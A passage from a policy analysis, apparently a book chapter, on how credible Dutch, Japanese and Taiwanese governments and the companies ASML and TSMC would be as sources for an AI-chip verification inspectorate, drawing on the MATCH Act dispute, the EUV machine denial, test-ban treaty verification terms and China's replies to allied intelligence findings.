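Wingtech has a lot of money at stake, so its view isn't good evidence of Beijing's. But the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, called the Dutch intervention "robbery in legal disguise" in October 2025. Karremans told parliament that he kept stressing the independence of the Dutch courts in his talks with Chinese officials. He doesn't seem to have changed China's public position, and an inspectorate that relied on a Dutch court to certify ASML's records could expect a similar response.

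In the Netherlands' favour, Dutch judges made the June minutes public by quoting them in a ruling, even though the minutes embarrassed a Dutch minister. If American officials pressed The Hague over an inspectorate's evidence, there is some chance that the pressure would become public in the same way.

### Pax Silica

In June 2026 the Netherlands formally joined Pax Silica, a group the US State Department set up in December 2025 to make its members less reliant on China for the raw materials and manufacturing behind AI. The first seven signatories included Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and the Dutch had taken part from the start without signing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*.

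Pax Silica is weaker evidence of dependence than Nexperia. The founding signatures were non-binding, and nothing reported about the group obliges members to hand over information on Chinese customers. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, also complained about the American bill aimed at ASML during the visit on which he signed. Still, a government that has joined a project to reduce reliance on China will find it harder to present itself as a neutral keeper of records on China.

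### The EUV machine that ASML says it never shipped

In the same month, ASML and the US government publicly disagreed about EUV machines in China, a subject that would matter to an inspectorate. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed one could be operating there. After Bloomberg reported this, ASML replied on 19 June that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any part specially designed for one.

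According to Gore-Langton, ASML supported its position by arguing that it would be close to impossible for anyone to move or run an EUV machine without ASML knowing. Each machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs around 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, and ASML builds only small numbers of them. A neutral auditor could test this claim by listing every EUV machine the company has built and confirming where each one is.

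The Americans offered much less. The Commerce Department didn't answer Bloomberg's repeated questions, including whether it had any proof. Senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they had indications of bad faith by ASML and pointed to exports of EUV-related equipment, but they refused to show any evidence because of its sensitivity. ASML's argument about size and weight doesn't apply to parts, which fit in ordinary crates, so the public has only the company's denial to go on for those.

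ASML had a strong interest in denying the accusation whether or not it was true, so the denial does little by itself to show that no machine reached China. It does show that ASML will contradict the US government in public on a question of fact. The dispute is also some evidence that ASML was not acting as Washington's informant in 2026. If it had been reporting on its Chinese customers, Lutnick would presumably have had less need to confront its executives, and his officials would have been slower to accuse it of bad faith. Baazil and Koc's claim is about 2023, however, and relations could have worsened since.

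Both sides may have been honest. Shah, Dey and Peverieri's *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* mentions an earlier Reuters report that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China. American agencies could have seen real signs of that work and wrongly concluded that one of ASML's own machines was there. An inspectorate with access to ASML's list of machines and the American file could probably have settled the question, but nobody had both, and the accusation remained unresolved.

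The Dutch government didn't go as far as the company. Shah and colleagues quote a foreign ministry statement that the Netherlands has clear rules, requires licences for listed equipment, enforces its policy very strictly and "steps in where necessary". The statement defended the Dutch licensing system, but in the quoted passages the ministry didn't tell Washington that no EUV machine was in China.

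### The MATCH Act

Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act is the strongest evidence that the Dutch government will resist Washington. The bill, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for China and would apply American restrictions to the companies of allies that refused. Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen* explains that the bill could reach ASML because the company's machines contain American parts and software. ASML could then hold an export licence that was valid under Dutch law but be unable to use it without breaking the American rule.

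Dutch ministers have objected to a US bill that would curb ASML's sales to China. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill passed (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If that failed, the government planned to ask Washington not to enforce the law and would consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and intends to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Sjoerdsma said other EU trade ministers gave him significant support, and a French minister said the EU would have a response if companies like ASML suffered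 (TV3, *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*).

The Dutch may lose this fight. By early December the bill's supporters had cleared the way to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent was needed, had given it. Congress still had to pass the whole package for the bill to become law. According to Amuse on X, the Senate's version would give Washington 150 days to act, with one possible extension of up to 90 days, while the House text set a limit of 240 days. If the bill passed, The Hague would have to choose between adopting the American rules and having them imposed on ASML at some point in 2027, unless the president found a way to avoid applying it.

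A late change to the text matters for verification. Earlier versions would have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the version Eastland describes would let it continue with American permission. ASML learns much of what it knows about Chinese plants by servicing their machines, so that knowledge would then depend on licences from Washington. To get a licence, ASML would presumably have to tell American officials which machine needed work and where it was. Washington would thus obtain by regulation much of what the book says ASML once offered voluntarily, and it would become hard to dispute China's suspicion that American officials see ASML's records first.

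If Washington refused the permits, ASML's records would go out of date. The Hindustan Times article quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, to then take over the machines, hire ASML's local staff and mine the machines' data. An inspectorate would have to ask that company for its service records. Beijing would probably trust those records more than ASML's, but Washington would probably trust them much less.

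### The November declaration and the Chinese reading of it

The day before Sjoerdsma spoke in parliament, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Beijing. Their joint statement, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026), reaffirms the importance of the two countries' consultations on export controls and adds consultations on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. On AI, the two sides recognise the need for international cooperation on its risks, support the United Nations "in fulfilling its due role" and welcome further exchange, but do not agree to formal consultations.

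The declaration doesn't mention verification or data, but it shows that the Netherlands already has a channel for discussing chip exports directly with China. The export-control talks had held their ninth meeting in Shenzhen on 5 November. If China disputed an ASML delivery record, the two governments could examine it in those talks before it became a public accusation. The Dutch endorsement of a UN role also fits Beijing's wish to put the UN at the centre of AI governance.

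Chinese commentary on the visit mostly presented the Netherlands as under American pressure but possibly moving closer to China. The Global Times (2026), a party-owned newspaper, quoted experts who thought the new Dutch government wanted to adjust its ties with China after disputes over semiconductors "under US influence". Cui Hongjian, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, said relations had suffered because the Netherlands had aligned itself with Washington on some issues. People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) described the MATCH Act as an attempt to dictate the choices of sovereign states. China's commerce ministry had promised in April to take necessary measures if the act passed.

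This sympathy doesn't extend to the Dutch supplying information. Zhou Mi, of a research institute under China's commerce ministry, told the Global Times that Washington was demanding that its allies "provide information and regulatory support" and rewrite their own rules. He included supplying information among the things the Dutch were right to resist. A Chinese official could use the same argument to reject a Dutch file on a Chinese plant, saying that Washington had extracted it from a reluctant ally.

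Zhou and Cui also give reasons to doubt that Dutch autonomy will last. Zhou noted that the Netherlands had already tightened its controls under American pressure. Cui saw a conflict between the country's practical interests and its security considerations, and thought that an easing of tension between the major powers might give it more room to act. By the same reasoning, it would have less room in a confrontation between Washington and Beijing, such as one over an accusation of cheating on an AI agreement. The Dutch might therefore have the least freedom when an inspectorate most needed them to act independently.

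All these comments come from English-language state media aimed at foreign readers, and they may differ from what officials in Beijing say to each other.

It is unclear whether any Chinese official or state outlet ever cited ASML's denial of June 2026. Citing it would have been convenient, because a Western company was contradicting an American accusation against China for which nobody had produced evidence. Yet the three Chinese articles above, which discuss American pressure on ASML at length, don't mention it. Beijing may not have wanted to draw attention to its own work on EUV machines, or the denial may have been old news by November. If Beijing did pass over it, a supplier's word in China's favour may count for less there than a simple count of independent sources would suggest.

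### Who speaks for the records

Washington can put pressure on the Dutch government and ASML in different ways. It can offer the government membership of groups like Pax Silica, show it intelligence or threaten ASML, the country's largest company. It can also go to ASML directly, as Lutnick did in June. The government says it is defending its right to set its own export rules, while ASML is defending its sales to China, which make up about a fifth of its total. If Baazil and Koc are right, ASML pursued those sales in 2023 against the government's wishes. These differences make it somewhat less likely that Washington could get both to tell the same false story, although a threat to ASML's access to American parts would worry the government as much as the company.

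The Dutch government and ASML would also provide different kinds of evidence. ASML's delivery and service logs date from before any dispute, and inspectors could check them on site. A Dutch government statement that China had cheated might rest on those logs, on Dutch intelligence or on an American file, and an outsider couldn't tell which. The neutral state in the earlier example put the chance of a Chinese violation at 50 percent after hearing the American report. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that ASML's log only repeats the American claim, and an 80 percent chance that a government statement without the log does. With the same error rates as before, a log that supported the American report would raise the state's estimate to 70 percent, while a government statement that did so would raise it to only 53 percent. The percentages are guesses, but they show why an inspectorate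 should ask for the log even if the Dutch government is willing to summarise it.

The government would still control access. It licenses ASML's exports, and it can also make a chip company report to it, as it did with Nexperia. When Karremans suspended his order, he still required Nexperia to tell him about any transfer of production equipment or knowledge between its sites. China would want to be sure that ASML's records reached an inspectorate without officials in The Hague first deciding what to include.

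Most of the evidence of independence comes from disputes in which Washington threatened ASML's sales to China or its reputation. Neither ASML nor the Dutch government has had to decide whether to report an American breach to an inspectorate, which is the test that would matter most to Beijing. ASML could report one, since it knows which American plants have its machines. But its shares trade on Nasdaq as well as in Amsterdam, and the American technology in its machines gives Washington a way to punish it for doing so.

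## How do Japan and Taiwan differ from the Netherlands as sources?

Japan and the Netherlands joined the American equipment controls together in January 2023, but Japan has had almost no official dialogue with China since late 2025, while the Dutch can still discuss a disputed delivery with Beijing. Taiwan's problem is older and deeper, because Beijing doesn't accept that the government in Taipei can speak for a state.

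### Japan's controls of 2023

On 31 March 2023 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that exporters would need a licence for 23 more types of chipmaking equipment. It issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) lists the items, which include machines for etching wafers, depositing films on them and cleaning them.

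The entry for lithography multiplies the wavelength of the machine's light in nanometres by 0.25, divides by the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can gather), and covers the machine if the result is 45 or less. An immersion machine using 193-nanometre light with an aperture of 1.35 comes out at about 36 and needs a licence, while a dry machine with the same light and an aperture of 0.93 comes out at about 52 and doesn't. The rule therefore covers Nikon's immersion machines, which compete with ASML's, but not older generations.

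Japan's export controls name no country. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation of the documents, notes that the controls apply to every destination, though much of the press assumed China was the target. According to the BBC's *US-China chip war*, METI's announcement mentioned neither China nor the United States, and the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan had not coordinated the move with the American restrictions.

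That is hard to reconcile with what Akira Amari, a former economy minister, had said in February. In Asia Financial's *Japan May Opt for Milder Chip Curbs on China Than US*, he said the Japanese government had briefed him on the deal with Washington and The Hague, which only the United States had acknowledged at that point. Nishimura may have meant only that Japan wrote its own list. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes differences from the American rules, including that Japan doesn't restrict the re-export of a machine it has licensed. Even so, his assurance, like the one Karremans gave the Dutch parliament about Nexperia, may be accurate as worded but would do little to persuade a reader in Beijing.

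Japan's export rules also treat China and the United States less evenly in practice than on paper. Japanese companies can ship the listed machines to the United States under a general bulk licence, without applying for each shipment. That licence doesn't cover China, so each shipment to a Chinese plant needs its own licence unless METI has granted the exporter a narrower bulk licence for an established customer. METI therefore probably knows far more about Chinese buyers than about American ones, and a report drawn from its files would skew an inspectorate's evidence, though nobody designed the system to do so. An inspectorate would have to get information on American deliveries from Tokyo Electron or Nikon.

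On 23 May 2023, China's commerce ministry called Japan's export controls an abuse, urged Japan to correct its "wrong practices" and reserved the right to retaliate, according to Xinhua's *China opposes Japan's export control measures for semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The reported statement doesn't mention the United States.

Ma Jihua, an industry commentator, says in Global Times' *China urges Japan to correct restrictions on chip exports, uphold free trade* (2023) that Japan had clearly acted in coordination with the American crackdown. Foreign minister Qin Gang had been blunter in April 2023, telling his Japanese counterpart that Washington had once used bullying tactics against Japan's own chip industry. DW's *Japan and China's foreign ministers discuss disputes* (2023) reports that he called Japan America's "minion", and Xie's *‘Don’t help a villain’* reports that he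 urged Japan not to "help a villain do evil". When METI announced controls on more than ten further items in April 2025, Beijing objected in much the same terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Vows to Respond to Japan’s Chips Export Controls* (2025).

### Treaty and intelligence ties

Japan's security treaty with the United States dates from January 1960. *Security Measures For The Protection Of Classified Military Information* (2007), an August 2007 agreement in "The World and Japan" Database, builds on the treaty by setting rules for the secrets the two governments share. Such agreements normally forbid the recipient to pass on the other side's information without permission. If a Japanese finding about a Chinese plant rested partly on American intelligence, Tokyo might therefore be unable to show an inspectorate its source.

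A separate, voluntary arrangement lets the United States, Japan and South Korea share classified information on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. Army Technology reports that the US defence department acts as the hub. The arrangement does not cover chips, but if the three countries shared information on Chinese computing in the same way, a Japanese and a South Korean report could both come from the US defence department, and two agreeing reports would then be worth little more than one.

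Japan has also been centralising its intelligence. On 31 July 2026 it opened a National Intelligence Bureau, which coordinates material from the police, the foreign and defence ministries and other organisations, and can require them to share it. The bureau has about 730 staff, the same as its predecessor (The Straits Times, *Japan launches National Intelligence Bureau amid counter-espionage push*). In *The Implications of Japan’s New National Intelligence Bureau*, Martin (2026) sees opportunities for deeper cooperation with Washington. In the Global Times article *A closer look at Japan’s newly launched ‘spy bureau’*, Huang and Xing (2026) see that cooperation as a "deep entanglement" with American agencies and a danger to the region. If the bureau can demand METI's licence files, it will become harder to tell a Japanese export record from an intelligence assessment.

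### The break with China since November 2025

On 7 November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told a parliamentary committee that a Chinese move against Taiwan involving warships could become a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, the legal condition for using force alongside an ally. Earlier prime ministers had expressed concern about Taiwan without saying how Japan would respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A spat over Taiwan is threatening China-Japan ties* (2025). On 10 November Takaichi refused to retract the remark but said she would avoid discussing specific scenarios in future.

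Beijing demanded a retraction of the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and, by the end of that month, signalled a renewed ban on Japanese seafood. It then restricted exports to Japan, according to The Straits Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* (2026). In January 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users. In February it barred such exports to 20 Japanese entities and put another 20 under closer scrutiny. China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) reports another announcement on 29 June covering the same number of entities.

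Chinese customs data for that month show no shipments of gallium, dysprosium, terbium or yttrium to Japan. In September, China began charging importers deposits of up to 99.2 percent on Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking material, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*.

A year after the remark, Beijing was still refusing intergovernmental dialogue (Jiji Press' *1 Year On, China Maintains Hard-Line Stance against Japan*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi shook hands with Takaichi but gave her no formal meeting. She told reporters there that Japan's position on Taiwan had not changed since 1972, when it recognised the government in Beijing. The next day the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Japan must "correct its wrong words and actions", according to The Straits Times' *China says Japan must change ‘attitude’,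 after Xi snub of Takaichi*.

A Japanese report on a Chinese chip plant would arrive during this quarrel, and one incident hints at how the two sides would handle a disputed fact. In December 2025 Japan said that Chinese fighter jets had twice directed targeting radar at its aircraft near Okinawa, and Beijing disputed the account. Instruments record radar signals, so experts from both sides could in principle have compared the data, but no joint examination seems to have taken place.

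The quarrel weakens one Chinese objection. Beijing has extended its trade truce with Washington and kept export controls on hold under it until 10 January 2027, while its curbs on Japan remain in force. Tokyo plainly has its own reasons for its China policy, but those reasons don't make Tokyo much more credible. In the earlier calculation, an even chance that the Dutch would repeat any American accusation cut the likelihood ratio of their report from 4 to 1.5. An even chance that Tokyo would endorse any accusation out of hostility to Beijing has the same effect.

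### Has Japan resisted the MATCH Act?

As far as the public record shows, Japan has not resisted the bill as openly as the Netherlands has. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) describes the Dutch campaign as a divergence between allies, and mentions a motion by ten Dutch lawmakers asking the European Commission to reject the bill's application outside the United States. No Japanese minister appears to have said anything comparable, although the bill targets both Tokyo Electron and ASML.

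Japan's disagreements with Washington have been quieter. In February 2023 Amari questioned whether Japan had to "exactly match" the strict American rules. In March 2024 then industry minister Ken Saito said Japan had no plans for new measures, and Asia Financial's *Japan ‘Not Planning’ to Widen China Chip Curbs Despite US Push* cites a Nikkei report that Japanese officials and companies were "taken aback" by American pressure. Domino Theory describes a letter from a US House committee urging Japan to tighten its controls after reports that talks were running late. As of June 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Tokyo Electron could still service equipment in Chinese plants where its American competitors could not.

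American complaints that Tokyo moves too slowly are probably better evidence of its independence than anything Tokyo has said. Japan has less room than the Netherlands to disagree publicly with Washington, because it relies on American forces for its defence and can hardly expect relief from Beijing if the two allies fall out. A Chinese official looking for a case of Japan contradicting the United States on a matter of fact would not find one as clear as ASML's over the EUV machine.

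### Taiwan's question of status

Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and rejects the authority of the government in Taipei. If an inspectorate circulated a report under the name of a Taiwanese ministry, Chinese diplomats would object to the name before anyone discussed the contents. Governments that wanted to avoid the issue could support the objection on procedural grounds without taking a view on the evidence. Beijing has objected to much smaller things, such as Takaichi's meeting with Taiwan's representative at the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea, even though Taiwan is a member of that forum.

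The IAEA stopped treating the Taipei authorities as the government of China in 1971, but its inspectors still check Taiwan's nuclear sites. The agency calls its dealings with Taipei non-governmental and lists the island as "Taiwan, China". Beijing has tolerated this since it joined the agency in 1984. An AI inspectorate could borrow the wording, but Beijing would not want the United States to be a party to a similar agreement, as it is to the nuclear safeguards agreement for Taiwan. Taiwan would also be supplying evidence against the mainland, whereas the nuclear inspectors check what Taiwan itself is doing.

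Taiwan has already taken sides against the Chinese companies that would matter most. In June 2025 its trade authorities added Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, which manufactures many of them, to a list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need a licence to supply. The United States had added Huawei to its own list in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. China's Taiwan Affairs Office accused Taiwan's government of serving American interests and said China would protect normal trade across the strait.

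Beijing's reply addressed motive and authority. It could hardly have disputed accuracy, because a list of this kind contains names rather than evidence. A Taiwanese file with shipment records would at least give Beijing specific claims to answer, but the listing makes it easy for Beijing to present any such file as the next step in the same policy.

Taiwan does sometimes refuse the United States. In the autumn of 2025, Lutnick proposed that the two each make half of the chips America needs, and Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said publicly that Taiwan would not agree. But that dispute was about where to build factories, and she had strong domestic reasons to say no.

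### Could Beijing listen to TSMC instead?

TSMC avoids the question of Taiwan's status almost entirely. It has plants in Nanjing and Shanghai, run by subsidiaries registered under Chinese law, so Chinese officials already receive its customs and tax documents without conceding anything on that question. Chinese customers provide roughly a tenth of its revenue. Beijing could accept a production log from TSMC as a company record, just as it could accept one from ASML.

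However, TSMC is subject to more American control than ASML. Its plants use American tools, and on that basis Washington has barred it since 2020 from making chips for Huawei. Its Nanjing plant also needs American permission, now renewed yearly, to receive American equipment. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chip companies for information on their supply chains. TSMC answered, but said it had not disclosed data on individual customers. A January 2025 rule required contract manufacturers to report to the department on some of the chip designers they serve. An American finding about a Chinese chip order may therefore rely on TSMC's own reports, in which case a later TSMC report that agreed with it would add no new evidence.

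The best test so far came in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart, found a TSMC-made processor in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. TSMC told the US Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In November, TSMC stopped making advanced AI processors for Chinese customers on US orders, and in January 2025 the US put Sophgo on its Entity List. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of that design.

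TSMC's records were presumably accurate throughout, in that they showed wafers made for Sophgo, but they did not identify the final user. An outside company, TechInsights, had to open the product to find that out. TSMC's records could then show how many chips it had made and when, which nobody could have learned by dismantling one device. An inspectorate would want both kinds of evidence. TechInsights is also easier to check than an intelligence service, since a Chinese laboratory could buy the same product and repeat the work.

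The case is less reassuring about TSMC's independence, because the company took the problem to Washington and American officials decided how to respond. Reuters reported in 2025 that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That risk would normally make TSMC's report to Washington more believable, but it also gives the company a reason to please the regulator.

TSMC knows more about American compliance than anyone else outside the United States because it makes Nvidia's processors. But if China thought TSMC might cover for Washington, a clean report would do little to reassure it, though a report of a violation would still be useful. Suppose China starts, as before, with a 50 percent suspicion of a secret American violation, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that TSMC would cover for Washington whatever was in its logs. With the same error rates as in the earlier example, a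 clean report would lower the suspicion only to about 47 percent. A report of a hidden American order would raise it to 80 percent, the same as if China had no such doubts, because a company that was covering up would never send one.

### The five sources compared

An asterisk marks an entry that is a judgement rather than a matter of record.

| | Netherlands | ASML | Japan | Taiwan | TSMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
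| Legal ties to Washington | NATO member | American parts bring it within reach of US rules | Security treaty of 1960; secrecy agreement of 2007 | No defence treaty; a US law of 1979 provides for arms sales | US rules on American tools; some reporting duties |
| Commercial interest in China | Large, mainly through ASML* | About a fifth of sales | Equipment sales; depends on Chinese minerals | Large but politically strained* | About a tenth of revenue; two plants |
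| Open disagreement with Washington | Strong, over the MATCH Act* | Strong, over the alleged EUV machine* | Mild* | Occasional* | Little in public* |
| Beijing's recognition | Full, with regular export-control talks | Accepted as a company | Full, but Beijing refuses talks | None | Accepted as a company* |
| What it could reveal about US compliance | Little beyond licence files* | Which American plants have its machines | Company deliveries; METI's files are probably thin* | Exports of chips and servers to America* | Production for most American AI chips |

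The five sources are not fully independent, because Washington could press Japan and Taiwan through their dependence on American protection, and ASML, TSMC and Tokyo Electron through the American technology they use. China would have to consider that one threat might have silenced several of them, so five clean reports might deserve little more weight than two.

The table also suggests that who signs the report matters more than the source's nationality. Beijing has no dealings with Taipei and few with Tokyo, but it deals every day with companies from both places. An inspectorate that got its records directly from the companies would avoid the question of Taiwan's status and most of the quarrel with Japan. It would still need the governments' consent, because they license the exports and could forbid the companies to hand anything over.

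## How does China receive findings from US-allied intelligence services?

In 1996 China told negotiators of a nuclear treaty what kinds of foreign evidence it would accept against itself. Most of its conditions would also apply to chip suppliers' records. Its public replies to accusations since then have been much vaguer. Comparing those replies with the 1996 conditions helps separate the objections an inspectorate could resolve from those Beijing would raise against any accuser.

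### The test-ban talks

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would forbid all nuclear explosions, was negotiated in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. The negotiators had to decide what evidence would let one state demand an inspection on another's territory. They planned a worldwide network of seismic and other stations under a new treaty organisation. The United States also wanted states to be able to use evidence from their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems, known as national technical means. Its systems were far ahead of everyone else's. Medeiros (2001) lists the use of national technical means among the issues on which the American and Chinese positions had seemed irreconcilable when the talks began.

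The United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996) summarises a speech of 6 June 1996 in which China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, set out its terms. He wanted the network's data to be the primary basis for an inspection request, because the treaty organisation would calibrate and certify the stations itself. Data from national technical means might have a supplementary role, but would have to be "technical, reliable, verifiable" and lawfully obtained. He complained that these capabilities varied greatly between countries. He said China was "categorically against" using human intelligence, meaning reports from spies and informants, to trigger inspections.

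The final text gave China part of what it wanted. A state can base its request on the network's data, on national technical means, or on both, so its own intelligence may be enough. But the information must be technical and consistent with international law, and 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council must approve the inspection. Beijing had pressed for more than a simple majority. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report on Stanford University's website that is sympathetic to Beijing, lists possible abuse of inspections as one of two points on which China held firm late in the talks.

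When China signed the nuclear test-ban treaty, it endorsed the treaty's verification measures but opposed "the abuse of verification rights by any country", including through espionage or human intelligence. The full declaration is on the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* page of the Dutch government's treaty database. On the same day, Iran asked states to phase out national technical means, such as satellites, as the treaty's monitoring network developed. China did not, so it has accepted on paper that evidence from American satellites could lead to an inspection of Chinese territory. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which isn't in force, so nobody knows how Beijing would react to a real request for an inspection.

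Whether evidence meets Sha's conditions depends more on its form than on the country it comes from. The table applies these conditions to what the chip suppliers could provide, and its entries are judgements.

| Evidence | Technical? | Could others verify it? | Objection China could still raise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASML's delivery log | Yes | Yes, by counting machines in the plant | No Chinese firm has such records on foreign plants |
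| TSMC's production log | Yes | Partly, against the company's other logs | Washington may have seen it first |
| What an ASML engineer noticed during a repair | Partly | Only if inspectors visit soon | This is human intelligence |
| A Dutch government statement without records | No | No | Nobody can tell where it came from |

Reports from ASML's engineers are harder to classify. If ASML reported the date of a repair, the machine's serial number and the part replaced, that would be a technical record. If its engineer added that the plant seemed to be building a second production line, China could call the engineer an informant. An inspectorate that wanted to stay within the terms of 1996 would ask for the service log and leave out the engineer's impressions. The whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues propose would face the same objection.

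The terms are thirty years old, and China has since built a large fleet of reconnaissance satellites, which weakens its complaint about unequal capabilities in satellite imagery. The complaint is still fair for chip records, because no Chinese company holds a position like ASML's in the American chip industry.

### What Beijing says about verification now

China's latest general statement on arms control, the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025), supports verification under several treaties. It calls for a legally binding verification mechanism for the ban on biological weapons, which has none, and reports that another of China's nuclear test-ban monitoring stations, in Kunming, was certified in August 2025. China also cites the monitoring network's findings when they help its case, and the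 Foreign Ministry did so in February 2026 in reply to an American accusation of secret testing.

By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and it says that no other member has received more. This record shows that China has no general objection to foreigners checking its industry. But the inspectors visited sites that China itself had declared. The convention also lets a member demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and no member has ever used that right, so the 701 inspections don't show how China would treat a foreign tip.

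The white paper doesn't discuss national technical means, but several passages bear on who may collect evidence. Beijing rejects "attempts to replace the UN platform" and opposes new chemical weapons investigations that bypass the convention's own mechanism. It also holds that each state should decide voluntarily what to disclose about its nuclear weapons. Using ASML's records would conflict with that principle, because they would reveal the contents of Chinese plants whether or not China chose to disclose them. The white paper's AI proposals deal with military uses and call for an inclusive international mechanism, but include no method for checking compliance.

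In May 2025, when the UN was considering a group of scientific experts on how to verify nuclear disarmament, China argued that verification "must be coupled to specific nuclear disarmament treaties". The Foreign Ministry's *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025) also said that the group should work by consensus and should not produce a universal template. By that logic, a reporting scheme that the Netherlands, Japan and the United States set up before any AI agreement would look illegitimate to Beijing, even if the agreement later adopted it unchanged. A consensus rule would also let the accused state block any finding.

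### Intelligence at the IAEA

The IAEA has used information from its members' intelligence services since the early 1990s. China doesn't appear to have given the agency terms as detailed as Sha's. It usually says that the agency should be objective and impartial. In the white paper, it asks for consensus among members on safeguards for the submarines that Australia is to get from the United States and Britain. China's votes on the agency's board are more informative than these statements.

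In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency showed its board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. When the board voted that April to report North Korea to the UN Security Council, only China and Libya voted against. In June 2011 China opposed reporting Syria over a building that Israel had bombed in 2007 and American intelligence had identified as a reactor.

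However, China didn't always vote that way. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant near Qom, which their intelligence services had been watching. Iran had told the agency about the plant a few days earlier, and inspectors went there in October. In November, China voted for a resolution criticising Iran. Two years later, the agency published evidence of past weapons work in Iran, based partly on information from more than ten member states, and China also supported the resolution that followed.

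The Qom vote is encouraging for an inspectorate, because inspectors had visited the plant and no country had to rely on Washington's claims about it. But politics also explains much of this record. China was protecting a neighbour in 1993 and cooperating with Washington on Iran in 2009, and since 2022 it has voted against Western resolutions on Iran. All of these votes also concerned other states, and China may be stricter about evidence against itself.

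### The Dutch malware report of February 2024

On 6 February 2024 the Dutch military and general intelligence services published a technical report on malware they had found in 2023 in a Dutch armed forces network. Its fewer than 50 users worked on unclassified research. The malware, called Coathanger, hid in firewalls made by the American company Fortinet and survived reboots and software updates. According to Brussels Signal's *Chinese spies hacked Dutch defence network last year* (2024), the services had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored actor was responsible, and had also found the malware on the network of a Western international mission.

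By June, after further investigation, the services thought the campaign had reached at least 20,000 devices worldwide. The Dutch NCSC's *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices* calls the campaign far more extensive than previously acknowledged.

The finding came from the Dutch services' own investigation of a break-in on a Dutch network. They published enough detail for other owners of the same firewalls to look for the malware, but they could not give outsiders a similar way to check their claim that the Chinese state was behind it.

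China replied the next day in two places. Its embassy in The Hague condemned "malicious speculations and groundless accusations", as Hong Kong Free Press' *As Netherlands accused Chinese hackers of spying, Beijing slams groundless claims* (2024) reports. The embassy also said China would not allow any country or individual to use Chinese infrastructure for attacks. This leaves open the possibility that someone else had worked through Chinese servers, which is the closest either reply comes to an alternative explanation.

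A reporter for the Dutch newspaper NRC asked China's foreign ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, whether the accusation was true. He replied that China was a major victim of cyberattacks and did not support hackers, and warned that false accusations and "bloc confrontation" would damage cooperation, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2024*. He twice avoided a question about China's relations with Fortinet, and he didn't discuss the malware or mention the United States.

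Six days earlier, the same spokesman had answered an American accusation that Chinese hackers were targeting US infrastructure. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on February 1, 2024* quotes him saying that Washington had no valid evidence and calling the United States "the origin and the biggest perpetrator of cyberattacks". On 7 February he also criticized American hacking at length, including hacking of US allies, but in reply to a Global Times question about two Chinese reports. He did not connect it to the Dutch finding, though he could easily have done so.

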